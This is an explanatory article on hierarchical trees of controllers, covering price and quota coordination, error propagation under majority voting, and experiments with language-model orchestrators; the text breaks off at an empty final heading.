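# Trees of AI controllers: how hierarchical coordination fails and what control theory says about its stability

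## What a tree of controllers is and where such trees are used

A controller is a device, program or person that measures something, compares the measurement with a target and acts to reduce the difference. In a hierarchical control system, many controllers share one large job and form a tree. The controllers at the bottom act directly on the machines or the task, and those above act only by instructing the ones below them. Power grids and factories have used such trees for decades. In the 2020s, software developers began building similar trees from language models.

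### The plant network

In a hypothetical network of 1,000 plants that make a perishable good, each plant has one AI controller that decides how much it makes. These are called *leaf controllers* because they sit at the bottom of the tree, where each acts directly on one plant. Every 100 leaf controllers report to a regional *coordinator*, a controller that can affect the plants only by sending directives to the controllers below it. The ten regional coordinators report to a national coordinator, the *root*. The tree has 1,011 controllers joined by 1,010 links.

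The *depth* of a tree is the number of levels between root and leaf, which here is one, the regional level. The *span* of a coordinator is the number of controllers directly under it, which is 100 for a region and 10 for the root. A controller sends up a *report*, which may hold measurements, forecasts or a summary of either. A coordinator sends down a *directive*, such as a production target, a price or a limit.

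Each leaf controller runs a *feedback loop*: it measures, corrects, and measures again to see what the correction did. Suppose a plant should hold 200 tonnes in stock but holds 120. Every hour its controller measures the deviation *e*, here 80 tonnes, and has the plant make *K* × *e* tonnes more than usual. *K* is the *gain*, the strength of the correction for a given deviation. If nothing else disturbs the stock, the deviation an hour later is (1 − *K*) × *e*. With a gain of 0.5, the shortfall goes from 80 tonnes to 40, 20 and 10. With a gain of 1.5, the deviation shrinks just as fast, but the plant swings from 80 tonnes short to 40 over, then 20 short, then 10 over, and a surplus of a perishable good spoils. With a gain of 2.5, the controller's own corrections make the deviation grow, from 80 tonnes short to 120 over to 180 short.

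A regional coordinator also runs a feedback loop, but a longer one. It receives reports from below, sends down a directive that 100 leaf controllers act on, and sees the effect in later reports. If the region is 1,000 tonnes short and the coordinator asks its plants for 500 tonnes more, its gain is 0.5.

### Why anyone builds a tree

Suppose each of the 1,000 plants reports every minute and a controller needs a tenth of a second per report. A single national controller running all the plants would get 100 seconds of work every minute and be 40 minutes behind after an hour. In the tree, each regional coordinator has ten seconds of work a minute, and the root, which reads ten regional summaries, has one second.

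A computer twice as fast would clear that backlog, so the calculation does not settle the matter. Interactions between plants are harder to handle with faster computers. Any two plants may compete for the same customers or lend each other stock, and 1,000 plants make 499,500 pairs. Increasing the number of plants tenfold, to 10,000, increases the number of pairs about a hundredfold, to nearly 50 million.

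Findeisen (1978), in *Hierarchical Control Systems*, an introduction for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, gave several reasons for hierarchies that have little to do with computing speed. Subsystems may be far apart, and messages between them cost money, arrive late or get distorted. Local units may have their own authority and withhold information. A nearby controller can also respond to a disturbance faster and more appropriately than a remote one, and a designer may hope that the system will survive the breakdown of one unit.

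These are reasons for local control, but they don't explain why coordinators are needed, since 1,000 independent leaf controllers would also be fast and close to their plants. According to Findeisen, purely local control may perform badly when subsystems are strongly connected. *Multilevel systems*, an overview from the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, states that large systems are too complex for one central algorithm and that their parts are too interdependent for separate ones.

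The coordinator's job must also be smaller than the whole job. Mesarovic, Macko and colleagues (1969) pointed out in *Control of Large Scale Systems* that if the upper unit must solve the entire problem, the units below merely pass on its decisions and the tree serves no purpose. They saw the art of design as finding a much simpler problem for the coordinator whose solution still serves the whole system.

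According to *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (2019), an ideal hierarchy has no sideways links, so a decision that involves several parts has to pass through a node above them all. For example, if two plants are five kilometres apart on either side of a regional border, and one has a surplus while the other is short, their request travels two links up to the root and the answer travels two links back down. The same work argues that even the most capable person can handle only a finite amount of complexity, so someone at the top may have many options and no means of choosing correctly among them. This argument doesn't depend on the decision maker being human, so it also applies to an AI controller.

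### When a tree fits: near-decomposability

Dividing the plants into ten regions leaves each regional coordinator with 4,950 pairs of plants to handle, and the root with 45 pairs of regions. Together they handle 49,545 pairs instead of 499,500. The other 450,000 pairs, of plants in different regions, enter the calculation only as part of regional totals. Whether this does harm depends on the *coupling* between the plants, which is the effect that one subsystem's behaviour has on another.

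In *The architecture of complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" when the links between its groups matter much less than the links within them. In the short run, each group behaves almost independently. Over longer periods, the groups influence one another, but mainly through their aggregate behavior.

Suppose that each day lorries close 30% of any difference in stock between plants in the same region, but only 1% of any difference between regions. After ten days, a difference within a region has shrunk to about 3% of its original size, while a difference between regions is still about 90% of its original size. By then a region's total stock describes the region well, so a root that reads ten totals and sends a directive once a week can work with those totals. This is also why designers like to make each level much slower than the one below.

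The plant network meets the condition if the good keeps for two days and lorries seldom cross a regional border. It fails if all 1,000 plants buy packaging film from one supplier who cannot make more. When one plant hoards film, the shortage falls on the 999 others, and 900 of them are in other regions, so the regional coordinator can see less than a tenth of the damage. More computing power in the region would not help, because the regional boundary contains most lorry traffic but not the effects of a film shortage.

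A company can put a separate coordinator in charge of film, or divide the work another way. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025), a position paper that applies Simon's idea to mixed teams of people and AI agents, notes that organisations can split the same related tasks by function, process or area. Each split gives a different tree and leaves different links uncovered.

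The philosopher Paul Cilliers, in his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, found the assumption of weak cross-links "a little optimistic". He argued that such links are nonlinear, which makes their effects difficult to predict in any general way, and he preferred to think of complex systems as decomposable and non-decomposable at once. This is a serious objection for a designer, because coupling measured on ordinary days may not predict the coupling on a day when a region loses 20 plants and every neighbour sends lorries across the border. It is a weaker objection to choosing a tree, which can work well on most days even if the rest need some other arrangement.

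### Three things that "hierarchy" can mean

Simon uses the word "hierarchy" for more than chains of command. *Hierarchical Structure*, a page of an online psychology text, quotes his definition of a hierarchic system as one made up of related subsystems, each again hierarchic, down to some lowest level of elementary parts. A cell in an organ fits that description, though the organ does not command the cell. In their 1970 book *Theory of Hierarchical, Multilevel Systems*, Mesarovic, Macko and Yasuhiko Takahara drew the finer distinctions that control engineers needed. Zaidi's *On the Generation of Multilevel Distributed Intelligence Systems Using Petri Nets* (1991) and Libosvar's *Hierarchies in Production Management and Control* (1988) both summarise the book.

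A *stratum* is a level of description. One can describe an industrial plant by the temperatures in its vessels, by the tonnes it makes per day, or as one line in a national supply table. Lower strata give more detail. All the strata describe the same plant, and no one in this hierarchy gives instructions to anyone else.

A *layer* is a level of decision complexity. Findeisen used a water supply with reservoirs as an example. The top layer plans a whole year with a crude model that leaves out the small and medium reservoirs or lumps them together. The next layer plans a month in more detail, aiming for the state that the yearly plan sets for the end of that month. The lowest layer plans one day and sets the outflow of every reservoir. One computer could run all three layers. He remarked that the arrangement would make little sense without the simplified models, because a top layer with the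 full model would already have computed everything that the lower layers compute.

An *echelon* is a level of organisation, determined by which units instruct which. Mesarovic and colleagues defined a hierarchy of echelons as a system in which some control units have access to the process only through other control units. The plant network is such a hierarchy, and so is any tree of AI controllers in the sense used here, where separate controllers exchange reports and directives. Findeisen added that the upper units set tasks for the lower ones and coordinate them but do not override their decisions. For example, a regional coordinator can lower a plant's target but cannot bypass the leaf controller to close a valve.

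Real trees mix these kinds. In the plant network, the root also uses the coarsest description (ten totals) and plans furthest ahead, and a single leaf controller may contain several layers of its own. Libosvar describes a four-layer design of this sort by Eckman and Lefkowitz, in which simple loops hold the process at a set point, an optimiser chooses the set point, a third layer adjusts the optimiser's model to past behaviour, and people at the top revise the criteria and the structure of the models. Writers also use the terms loosely. IEEE's *Hierarchical Systems* applies the word "strata" to levels of authority, which Mesarovic, Macko and Takahara would have called echelons. The lines in a diagram of stacked boxes may mean "is a coarser picture of", "plans further ahead than" or "gives directives to". It is useful to check which, because some failures, such as losing a coordinator, can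 happen only in the last kind.

### Three existing trees

India runs its electricity grid through control rooms called load despatch centres. Grid-India's *Citizens Charter* lists one national centre, in New Delhi, and five regional ones, in New Delhi, Kolkata, Mumbai, Bengaluru and Shillong. Each state also has its own centre, according to the energy website Green Clean Guide, and the power stations and substations are below the state centres. The tree has a depth of two because there are regional and state centres between the root and the leaves. The Electricity Act requires a state centre to comply with its regional centre's directions, according to a section cited by CERC, the central electricity regulator.

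Each level manages the connections between the groups one level down, which is the division one would choose for a nearly decomposable system. The national centre schedules the flow of electricity over the lines between regions, according to *Functions of NLDC* by POSOCO (now Grid-India). The regional centre supervises the transmission system between states, according to the text of the Act published by the Puducherry Electricity Department, and the state centre looks after operation within the state. The grid fits that description only partly, because regions that share one alternating-current network share one frequency, and a failure can cross a regional border in seconds, as happened in the blackouts of July 2012. SolarQuarter (2026) reports that a new operating procedure, issued on 19 August 2026, replaces all earlier ones from the national and regional centres and sets out duties at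 national, regional and state level.

Factories commonly follow ISA-95, an International Society of Automation standard for connecting business systems with production. It distinguishes five levels. Level 0 is the physical process, level 1 is the sensors and actuators, and level 2 is the automatic control loops and the screens operators use to supervise them. Level 3 covers running production over shifts and days, and level 4 covers business planning over weeks and months. The levels classify functions, so they are closer to layers than to echelons, and one machine may perform the functions of two levels. A company has a tree of echelons when one planning office oversees several plants, each plant has several production lines, and each line has many loop controllers.

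The most recent of the three is the language-model orchestrator. One language model receives a task, splits it up and writes instructions (the directives) for other model instances, called sub-agents. Each sub-agent works with its own tools and context, then sends back a result or a summary (the report). In the simplest version the orchestrator is directly above the sub-agents, so the depth is zero, and the tree may last only as long as the task.

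Not every orchestrator is a control system. Findeisen reserved the word "control" for cases where a system is running, disturbances act on it, and current information is used to improve decisions. He called it planning or scheduling when the only data come from a model made in advance. An orchestrator that splits a question once and joins the answers is closer to a planner. It becomes a coordinator in the full sense when it reads the sub-agents' reports and changes its directives in response.

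### Where learned controllers stand in 2026

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training data, whereas a conventional controller follows a rule written by an engineer. Language models are the most flexible learned controllers and the hardest to describe by a rule. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how they are increasingly used for planning, analysis and decisions made with software tools. In such digital work, language models serve as both leaf controllers and coordinators.

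The same survey finds these systems fragile on long tasks. After a wrong early decision, later steps tend to be consistent with one another but reinforce the mistake. Cai and colleagues attribute much of this fragility to missing control, more than to weak reasoning. They separate the model, which proposes the next step, from a process that decides whether to accept the step, check it, try another, go back or stop. On that view, a plant owner would have to build this process around a language model before using it as a controller.

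In physical systems, it is safest to treat the extent of live use of learned controllers as unknown, whether for leaf controllers in plants, regional coordinators or the root of a national network. *Physical AI* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, reviews applications in manufacturing, infrastructure and robotics. Its list of applications does not show how many installations have a learned controller acting on a live process with no person in between. The team also writes that the field has not agreed on its definition, technical landscape or core challenges, and describes the move from narrow automation to more general systems as work still to do. The Indian procedure of August 2026 assigns the duties at its three levels to grid agencies, which is not evidence of learned control.

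Evidence about a tree the size of the plant network therefore has to come from conventional control trees and from experiments with language models. Conventional trees come with mathematical proofs, long operating experience and records of large breakdowns, but their controllers are engineered rules and trained people. The experiments test AI controllers directly, but mostly in small teams of agents that work on text, code or simulated tasks, where errors can't spoil a product or overload a line.

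Some findings carry over to AI controllers better than others. Findeisen thought that, for general principles, it is irrelevant "to a certain degree" whether computers or people make the decisions, assuming both decide on the same rational grounds. Findings about late reports, crude totals or a missing coordinator should still hold when the controller changes, because they concern what information is where and when. Findings that rest on a known gain are harder to transfer. A rule with a gain of 0.5 responds to an 80-tonne shortfall with 40 extra tonnes every time, whereas a language model may respond to the same report with 40 tonnes today and 100 tomorrow. An engineer would have to measure how much its responses vary before applying any theorem that takes the gain as given.

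## Coordination: dividing one goal among many controllers

Coordination means choosing directives so that the controllers below, each solving only its own problem, together solve the common one. Suppose a region of the plant network has to make 5,000 tonnes a day as cheaply as possible. Each leaf controller has information only about its own plant's costs, and the cheapest output for a single plant is zero. Without directives, all 100 plants would therefore produce nothing. The regional coordinator has to use prices, quotas or other directives to change the local problems until their solutions add up to 5,000 tonnes a day at the lowest total cost.

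Sometimes no directive can do this. *Coordinability of dynamic systems* (Takahara and Mesarovic, 1969) calls a group of subsystems *coordinable* if a unit above them can influence their local problems so that they achieve the overall task. Coordinability depends on the kind of directive as well as on the plants, so the same plants may be coordinable by quotas but not by prices.

### How a coordinator can tell that it has succeeded

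A coordinator that leaves most of the problem to other controllers cannot compare its result with the true optimum, so it needs a simpler test. Mesarovic and colleagues proposed two such tests.

Under the *interaction prediction principle*, the coordinator tells each controller what to expect from the others. Each controller treats the prediction as fixed and finds its best response. The coordinator compares the predictions with what the responses would produce, corrects the predictions and repeats the process until the two match.

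Correct predictions do not guarantee a good result. Suppose two plants share a loading depot, and each would ideally send 15 lorries there every morning. Sending *m* lorries instead costs a plant (15 − *m*)²/2, and congestion costs each plant a quarter of the product of the two plants' lorry numbers. If the coordinator tells each plant to expect 12 lorries from the other, each minimises its own cost by sending 15 − 12/4 = 12. Both predictions are correct, but the total cost is 81, whereas it would be 75 if each plant sent 10. The plants send too many lorries because each ignores the delay it causes the other. If the coordinator adds a charge of 2.5 per lorry, the only correct prediction is 10 lorries from each plant.

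Under the *interaction balance principle*, the coordinator changes the local goals, usually with a price, and each controller also chooses the inputs from the others that would best serve its own goal. Suppose one plant makes a syrup that another uses. At a price of 10, the maker would do best to supply 60 tonnes and the user to buy 80, so the coordinator raises the price until the two quantities match.

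Mesarovic and colleagues distinguished two conditions. A principle is *applicable* if passing its test guarantees the overall optimum. A system is *coordinable* by that principle if the principle is applicable and some directive passes the test. They proved that the balance principle is applicable when the overall cost is the sum of the local costs and the coordinator's changes cancel out, as payments do when one plant receives what another pays. To prove that a suitable price exists, they needed further assumptions, including strictly convex costs, which roughly means that each extra tonne costs more than the one before.

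### Coordination by price

Engineers call the price method *dual decomposition*. One round has three steps:

1. The coordinator sends every plant the same price *p* per tonne.
2. Each leaf controller finds the output that gives its plant the largest surplus of revenue over cost at that price, and reports this output.
3. The coordinator adds up the outputs and raises the price by *s* times the shortfall. If there is a surplus, it lowers the price by the same rule.

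The coordinator doesn't need the plants' cost functions. Suppose plant *i* pays *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ²/2 to make *x*ᵢ tonnes. One more tonne then costs about *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, so the plant gains by increasing output until this equals the price *p*. It therefore reports *x*ᵢ = *p*/*a*ᵢ. If *a*ᵢ is small, the cost of each extra tonne rises slowly, so the plant's output responds strongly to the price.

Let *S* be the sum of 1/*a*ᵢ over all plants and *D* the total they have to make. At price *p* they offer *pS* tonnes, so the right price is *D*/*S*. The next price is *p* + *s*(*D* − *pS*). Subtracting *D*/*S* from this shows that each round multiplies the deviation from the right price by 1 − *sS*. The exchange converges only if *sS* is between 0 and 2. The product *sS* is the coordinator's gain, and it plays the same role as *K* did for the stock of a single plant.

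If every *a*ᵢ is 1, *S* is the number of plants, so the limit on *s* is 1 for two plants and 0.02 for 100. An engineer might test the rule with *s* = 0.5 on two plants that have to make 100 tonnes between them. Starting from zero, the price reaches 50 after one round, and each plant makes 50 tonnes, so together they meet the target exactly. If the engineer then uses the same rule and the same *s* for 100 plants of the same kind that have to make 5,000 tonnes, the right price is still 50, but each round multiplies the deviation from it by −49. A price of 49 becomes 99 and then −2,351.

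The number of reports a coordinator receives is a poor guide to the limit on *s*. If the root sends one national price through the ten regions, it gets back ten totals, but 1,000 plants respond to the price, so the limit is 0.002 rather than the 0.2 that ten plants would allow.

The simplest remedy is to divide the shortfall by the number of plants before multiplying by *s*. If every *a*ᵢ is 1, the limit on *s* is then 2 for a network of any size. This fails if the new plants respond more strongly than the old ones, since a single plant with *a*ᵢ = 0.01 responds as strongly as 100 ordinary plants. A safer method is to change the price slightly and measure *S* from how far the total moves, but this takes extra rounds every time plants join. A very small *s* also works but is slow. With *sS* = 0.1, removing 90% of the deviation takes 22 rounds. Late replies lower the limit further.

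If the exchange stops early, the total is wrong. Suppose two plants with *a*₁ = 1 and *a*₂ = 3 must together make 100 tonnes. The right price is 75, at which they make 75 and 25 tonnes. If the last price sent is 60, they make 60 and 20 tonnes, and customers are 20 tonnes short. It is therefore best to finish exchanging plans before production starts, because if the plants act on every trial price, each error causes a real shortage or spoiled stock.

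### Coordination by quota

In the quota method, or *primal decomposition*, the coordinator tells each plant how much to make. The plant's leaf controller finds the cheapest way to make that amount and reports the plant's *marginal cost*, the cost of making one more tonne. The coordinator then moves some of the quota from plants with high marginal costs to plants with low ones.

If the same two plants start with quotas of 50 tonnes each, they report marginal costs of 50 and 150. If the coordinator moves a tenth of a tonne for every unit of difference, the quotas become 60 and 40. Customers still get their 100 tonnes if the exchange stops there, but the cost is 4,200, 12% above the minimum of 3,750. For a perishable good that people need every day, paying 12% too much is usually better than being 20 tonnes short. The quota method also has a gain limit. In this example, moving more than half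 a tonne per unit of difference would make the quotas overshoot the cheapest split by more each round.

An early version came from economic planning in Hungary. The economist János Kornai and the mathematician Tamás Lipták circulated it in May 1962 through the Computing Centre of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, according to the introduction to their mimeographed *Two-Level Planning* (1963). The published article, *Two-Level Planning* (1965), divides one large linear planning problem among sectors of the economy, with a centre that allocates resources to them.

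Kornai (1975), in *Mathematical Planning of Structural Decisions*, describes the exchange in detail. The centre sends each sector a supply task, a quota for each material and a labour quota. The sector works out its best plan within those figures and returns a *shadow price* for each, which is how much its result would improve if the centre eased that figure slightly. In this model the result was the country's foreign currency earnings.

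If the centre gave all the electricity to whichever sector reported the highest shadow price for it, another sector would probably report the highest price in the next round, and the quotas would swing between extremes. Kornai and Lipták prevented this by averaging. In round *N* the new allocation gets a weight of only 1/*N*, so in the tenth round at most a tenth of the electricity moves to the favoured sector. The centre's gain shrinks with each round, which damps the swings but slows late corrections.

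In each round, the centre also calculates a lower bound, which is what the sectors can achieve with their present quotas, and an upper bound, which no plan can exceed. The centre stops when the gap between them is small enough, so the exchange only has to find a plan known to be close to the optimum.

Early plans can still be poor. Kornai reports that the plan's value usually fluctuated strongly in the first rounds. He compared his and Lipták's method with one by George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe, in which the centre sends prices and blends the sectors' successive proposals into a workable plan. Plans made that way improved steadily, which Kornai thought was the method's most important advantage, since planners already had an official plan and wanted a better one soon. Once the centre has a workable plan to start from, the blending also removes the usual drawback of stopping a price exchange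 early. But the centre has to solve an optimisation problem of its own, and Hungarian computers of the mid-1960s could only handle about 100 sectors and central constraints in total. The central calculations in Kornai and Lipták's method were so simple that they hardly needed a computer.

Shadow prices are also valid only within a limited range. A sector may truthfully report that one more unit of electricity is worth 60, but after ten units its machines are at full capacity and the next unit is worth nothing. Lacaze (1978), in *Two Linear Decentralized Procedures*, proposed two methods that use each price only within its valid range. Lacaze thought this avoided the main difficulty of Kornai and Lipták's procedure.

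In the mid-1960s Kornai also described a system very close to the plant network, a pyramid of computing centres with the National Planning Board at the top, the leading institutions of each sector in the middle and enterprises at the bottom. The centres would be linked by telex and would exchange quotas and shadow prices. He admitted that this might look utopian and that nobody had yet proved that an exchange with more than two levels would converge, although he believed it possible. Even when such an exchange converges, adding levels makes it slower, because a region can report a correct marginal cost only after dividing its own quota well. If that takes 20 rounds each time, and the root needs 20 national rounds, the plants go through 400 rounds.

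Andreff (2021), in *Janos Kornai*, calls it a paradox that Kornai, who designed this algorithm, came to lean towards Friedrich Hayek's view that a socialist economy is impracticable without actual market prices to convey information. The mathematics assumes that the reports are true, but a sector may report falsely if it expects a larger quota in return. False reporting is less of a problem for an owner who can inspect every leaf controller than for a ministry dealing with enterprises, but it is still a problem.

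### On-off plants, impossible quotas and inexact controllers

The price method assumes that a slightly higher price brings slightly more output, but many machines can only be on or off. Suppose ten identical plants can each either make 500 tonnes a day at a cost of 20,000 or shut down at no cost, and the region needs 2,000 tonnes a day. Below a price of 40 per tonne no plant runs, and above 40 all ten run and make 5,000 tonnes. At exactly 40 each plant breaks even whether it runs or not, so the total depends on how the controllers break ties. Any four plants would meet the need, but no price reliably results in exactly four running. These plants do not meet the convexity assumption in Mesarovic and colleagues' theorem, so its guarantee does not apply to them.

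The coordinator can charge each plant a slightly different fee, so that they start one at a time as the price rises. The fees make some plants look slightly more expensive than they are, and the total still changes in steps of 500 tonnes. If the region needs 2,200 tonnes, it must have one adjustable plant, waste 300 tonnes, or fall 200 tonnes short. Alternatively, the coordinator can decide which plants run, but then it has to know every plant's costs and search the possible combinations, which number about 10³⁰ for 100 plants. Good optimisation software skips nearly all of them, but it isn't guaranteed to always finish before the next shift.

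Quotas fail when a plant cannot meet them. A plant with a capacity of 70 tonnes and a quota of 80 cannot solve its local problem, so it has no marginal cost to report. Kornai's sector models included an unlimited import, which in some sectors was fictitious and had a very high cost. In the plant network, the leaf controller could cover the missing ten tonnes with a fictitious import at 1,000 per tonne and report a marginal cost of 1,000, after which the coordinator would move the quota elsewhere. Someone then has to check that the final plan contains no fictitious tonnes. The cost of the fictitious import is also hard to set. If it is too low, the cheapest plan may include fictitious goods, and if it is very high, one overloaded plant can cause large swings in the quotas. The coordinator could instead ask for capacities in advance, but this makes reports longer, and a regional total may hide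 the limits of single plants.

Plans that experts prepare carefully can also contain impossible targets. Kornai records that in December 1968 Hungarian planners used traditional methods to draft a proposal for the next five-year plan. In February 1969, calculations with a mathematical model showed that the proposal was infeasible. The next calculations, in April, were meant to identify changes in the limits that would make it feasible.

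Both methods assume that each leaf controller solves its problem exactly, which no learned controller is guaranteed to do. A consistent error does little harm under the price method. Suppose two plants with *a*ᵢ = 1 have to make 110 tonnes, and one of them always makes 20% more than is optimal at the given price. The price settles at 50, and the plants make 60 and 50 tonnes, which add up to the required total. The cost is 3,050, less than 1% above the minimum of 3,025.

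Unpredictable errors are more serious when there is a hard limit, such as the capacity of a shared cold store. *Hierarchical MPC for coupled subsystems using adjustable tubes* (Raghuraman and Koeln, 2022) offers a remedy for two-level systems in which each controller repeatedly uses a model to plan ahead. The upper controller plans a path for every subsystem, sets how far each may deviate from it, and tightens the shared limits enough to cover all the permitted deviations. If 100 plants share a cold store of 1,000 tonnes and each may exceed its planned delivery by one tonne, the upper controller plans for only 900 tonnes. If each may exceed it by two tonnes, it plans for 800.

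A larger allowance lets a plant run better by its own measure but leaves more of the store empty, so the upper controller adjusts the allowances as conditions change. Raghuraman and Koeln prove that a linear system stays within its limits for any number of lower controllers, provided those controllers stay within their bounds, and they demonstrate the method in a numerical example. A language model is not guaranteed to stay within its bounds, so a plant owner would have to add a fixed rule that blocks any output outside the allowance.

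### Language models as coordinators

A language-model coordinator usually assigns tasks in words rather than through prices or numerical quotas. *From MAS to MARS* (Bai, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested such a coordinator in a simulated hospital. A manager running on OpenAI's GPT-4o directed three robots that could guide staff to a room, collect their details and display a plan. Each robot had its own tool, and the manager had none. The team had to carry out four tasks in a fixed order. In the script, the health worker whom the first robot had to fetch was unavailable.

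The researchers ran the scenario five times with basic instructions and five times with a detailed knowledge base that explained the roles, the tools and how to recover from failures. They scored each behaviour as 0, 0.5 or 1. With the knowledge base, the average score for delegating tasks to the right robot rose from 0.33 to 0.73, and the overall success rate rose from 45% to 73%. The score for dealing with reported problems in time was zero in both conditions. In eight of the ten runs, the manager did its subordinates' work or gave them its own.

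The manager judged almost perfectly whether a task had succeeded, with scores of 0.93 and 0.97, but it did not close the feedback loop by acting on the failures it recognised. Bai and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck was the system's structure and not a lack of information. The experiment is better evidence against a lack of information than for a structural bottleneck, because every run used the same model and software framework, and a weak model could have produced the same result.

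A follow-up study built two-way communication into a different framework and compared GPT-4o with o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. o3 planned and directed the team better but also failed in more varied ways. These tests were small, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a coordinator would fail in 2026. They are still a reason for a plant owner to test separately whether a coordinator notices a problem and whether it then changes its directives.

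### When the decomposition itself is wrong

Bai and colleagues fixed the four tasks in advance, so their manager had to assign the work but not divide it. A coordinator that also divides the work can leave out something that connects the parts. The local solutions may then all be correct but together fail to solve the common problem.

Suppose the region's 100 plants have to make 5,000 tonnes, and every *a*ᵢ is 1. Fifty old plants use two rolls of packaging film per tonne, and fifty new ones use one. The supplier can deliver 6,500 rolls. A coordinator that doesn't account for the film limit sends out a price of 50, and every plant plans to make 50 tonnes. The total is right and the exchange appears to have converged, but the plan needs 7,500 rolls, 1,000 more than the supplier can deliver.

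Once production starts, the film runs out. If the supplier gives each plant an equal 65 rolls, the old plants can make at most 32.5 tonnes each and the new ones 65, for a total of 4,875 tonnes. The coordinator responds to the shortfall by raising the price. Once every plant has reached its film limit, further increases can't raise output, so the region stays 125 tonnes short while the price keeps rising. A smaller *s* would slow the price rise but wouldn't reduce the shortfall.

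One plan that works is for each old plant to make 30 tonnes and each new plant 70. No single output price can produce this plan, because old and new plants have the same production costs and respond to that price in the same way. The coordinator has to add a second price, for film. At 110 per tonne of output and 40 per roll of film, an old plant earns 30 on its first tonne after paying for film and a new plant earns 70, so they choose to make 30 and 70 tonnes respectively. This remedy adds another quantity to report and another price to adjust, and it works only after someone has noticed that film matters.

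A language-model orchestrator can make the same kind of mistake in software. It might assign two halves of a program to separate sub-agents without specifying the format in which the halves must exchange data. Each sub-agent picks a format and its half passes its own tests, but the halves do not work together. Running the sub-agents again may produce another mismatch. Asking the same orchestrator for several new plans may not help either. Cai and colleagues point out that more sampling can reduce random variation without reducing a shared systematic error.

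The coordinator therefore has to test the assembled result against the original goal, as well as checking each part. Leaf controllers also need a way to report why they missed a target, since "32 tonnes, no film left" is far more useful to the coordinator than "32 tonnes". Both measures add to the coordinator's job, which dividing the problem was meant to keep small. Changing the division halfway may also mean throwing away finished work, so it helps to try a new decomposition first on a few plants that differ from one another. A pilot with only new plants would not have revealed the shortage, because at one roll per tonne each plant would have needed only 50 rolls from an equal share of 65.

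## Errors: when a tree corrects them and when it multiplies them

A tree can correct nearly all the errors that start in its leaf controllers and still spread every error that starts in a coordinator. When a leaf controller misjudges its plant and sends up a false report, the coordinator can compare that report with others before acting on it. But a coordinator that misjudges its region sends a false directive down, and all the leaf controllers below act on it.

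### Majority votes

Suppose a delivery of packaging film may be contaminated, and each leaf controller judges from its own plant's tests whether it is. Each judgement is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. A coordinator takes three judgements and adopts the majority view. It is wrong if all three are wrong, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Adding these gives the coordinator's error rate:

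*p*′ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

If each leaf controller is wrong 10% of the time, the coordinator is wrong 2.8% of the time. If three such coordinators, with nine leaves in total, report to another one that also takes the majority view, the error rate falls to 0.23%. Adding one more level, for 27 leaves, lowers it to 0.0016%.

Voting reduces errors only if the leaf controllers are right more often than not. The change in error rate from one level to the next is *p*′ − *p* = −*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*p*), so errors become rarer when *p* is below 1/2 and more frequent when it is above. Leaf controllers that are wrong 60% of the time produce error rates of 65%, 72% and 80% at the next three levels. Even a model that is right 90% of the time overall may be wrong 60% of the time about one unusual kind of contamination, and voting makes errors about that kind more frequent.

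The formula also assumes that coordinators count correctly. If each coordinator reports the opposite of the majority view with probability *q*, its error rate is *q* + (1 − 2*q*)(3*p*² − 2*p*³), which is never less than *q*. With *q* at 1%, the root will be wrong at least 1% of the time however many leaves vote. If *q* is above 1/6, each extra level moves the error rate closer to 1/2, the rate of random guessing. It is safer to have ordinary code do the counting, because a short program almost never miscounts, while a language model reading 100 prose reports might.

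### Pairs, relays and short trees

Engineers have studied the same problem in sensor networks. *Error Probability Bounds for Balanced Binary Relay Trees* (Zhang, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2011) analyses a tree in which each node above the leaves receives two yes-or-no messages and passes on one. *Error Probability Bounds for M-ary Relay Trees* (Zhang, Chong and colleagues, 2012) points out that if each node in such a tree takes a majority vote and settles ties with a coin toss, the error rate stays exactly the same at every level.

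A better rule treats the two possible mistakes separately. Let α be the probability of a false alarm, which means reporting contamination when the film is clean, and β the probability of a missed alarm. The two options are:

- If α is no larger than β, the node raises the alarm when either message does. Then α′ = 1 − (1 − α)² and β′ = β².
- If α is larger than β, the node raises the alarm only when both messages do. Then α′ = α² and β′ = 1 − (1 − β)².

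Each step reduces the larger error rate and increases the smaller one. With 16 leaves and both rates at 10%, the recursion gives these results:

| Leaves below the node | False alarms | Missed alarms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| 4 | 3.6% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 8 | 0.13% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| 16 | 0.26% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

If all 16 leaves instead send their votes straight to one centre, which follows the majority and breaks ties with a coin toss, the centre is wrong about 0.003% of the time. The pairwise tree is wrong about 60 times as often with the same 16 judgements. The centre can distinguish a vote of 16 to 0 from a vote of 9 to 7, whereas each node in the tree passes on only a yes or a no.

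The gap widens as the number of leaves, *N*, grows. In a *star*, where every leaf reports directly to the centre, the logarithm of 1/(error rate) grows in proportion to *N*, but Zhang and colleagues proved that in the pairwise tree it grows only in proportion to √*N*. To go from one error in a thousand to one in a million, a star needs roughly twice as many leaves and a pairwise tree roughly four times as many. The square-root growth remains even if some leaves send no report, according to a companion paper, Zhang, Pezeshki and colleagues (2011), *Error Probability Bounds for Binary Relay Trees with Crummy Sensors*.

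The pairwise tree is the worst case because it is as tall as such a tree can be. If each node has *M* children and uses majority voting, the square root becomes a higher power of *N*. A formula that Zhang and colleagues derived in 2012 gives a power of 0.63 for three children and 0.85 for 100, and the power approaches 1, the value for a star, as *M* grows. They also cite an earlier result that, with the best rules for combining messages, the error rate falls as fast as in a star if the tree has a fixed maximum height and nearly all its nodes are leaves.

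The plant network is short and wide, and nearly all its controllers are leaves. Even if each leaf were wrong 40% of the time, a majority vote of the 100 plants in a region would be wrong about 2.2% of the time, and a majority vote of the ten regions would be wrong less than once in a million votes. A direct vote of all 1,000 plants would be wrong less than once in a billion. No plant owner would notice the difference, so there is little reason to remove the regional level as long as errors are independent.

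### Approval at every level

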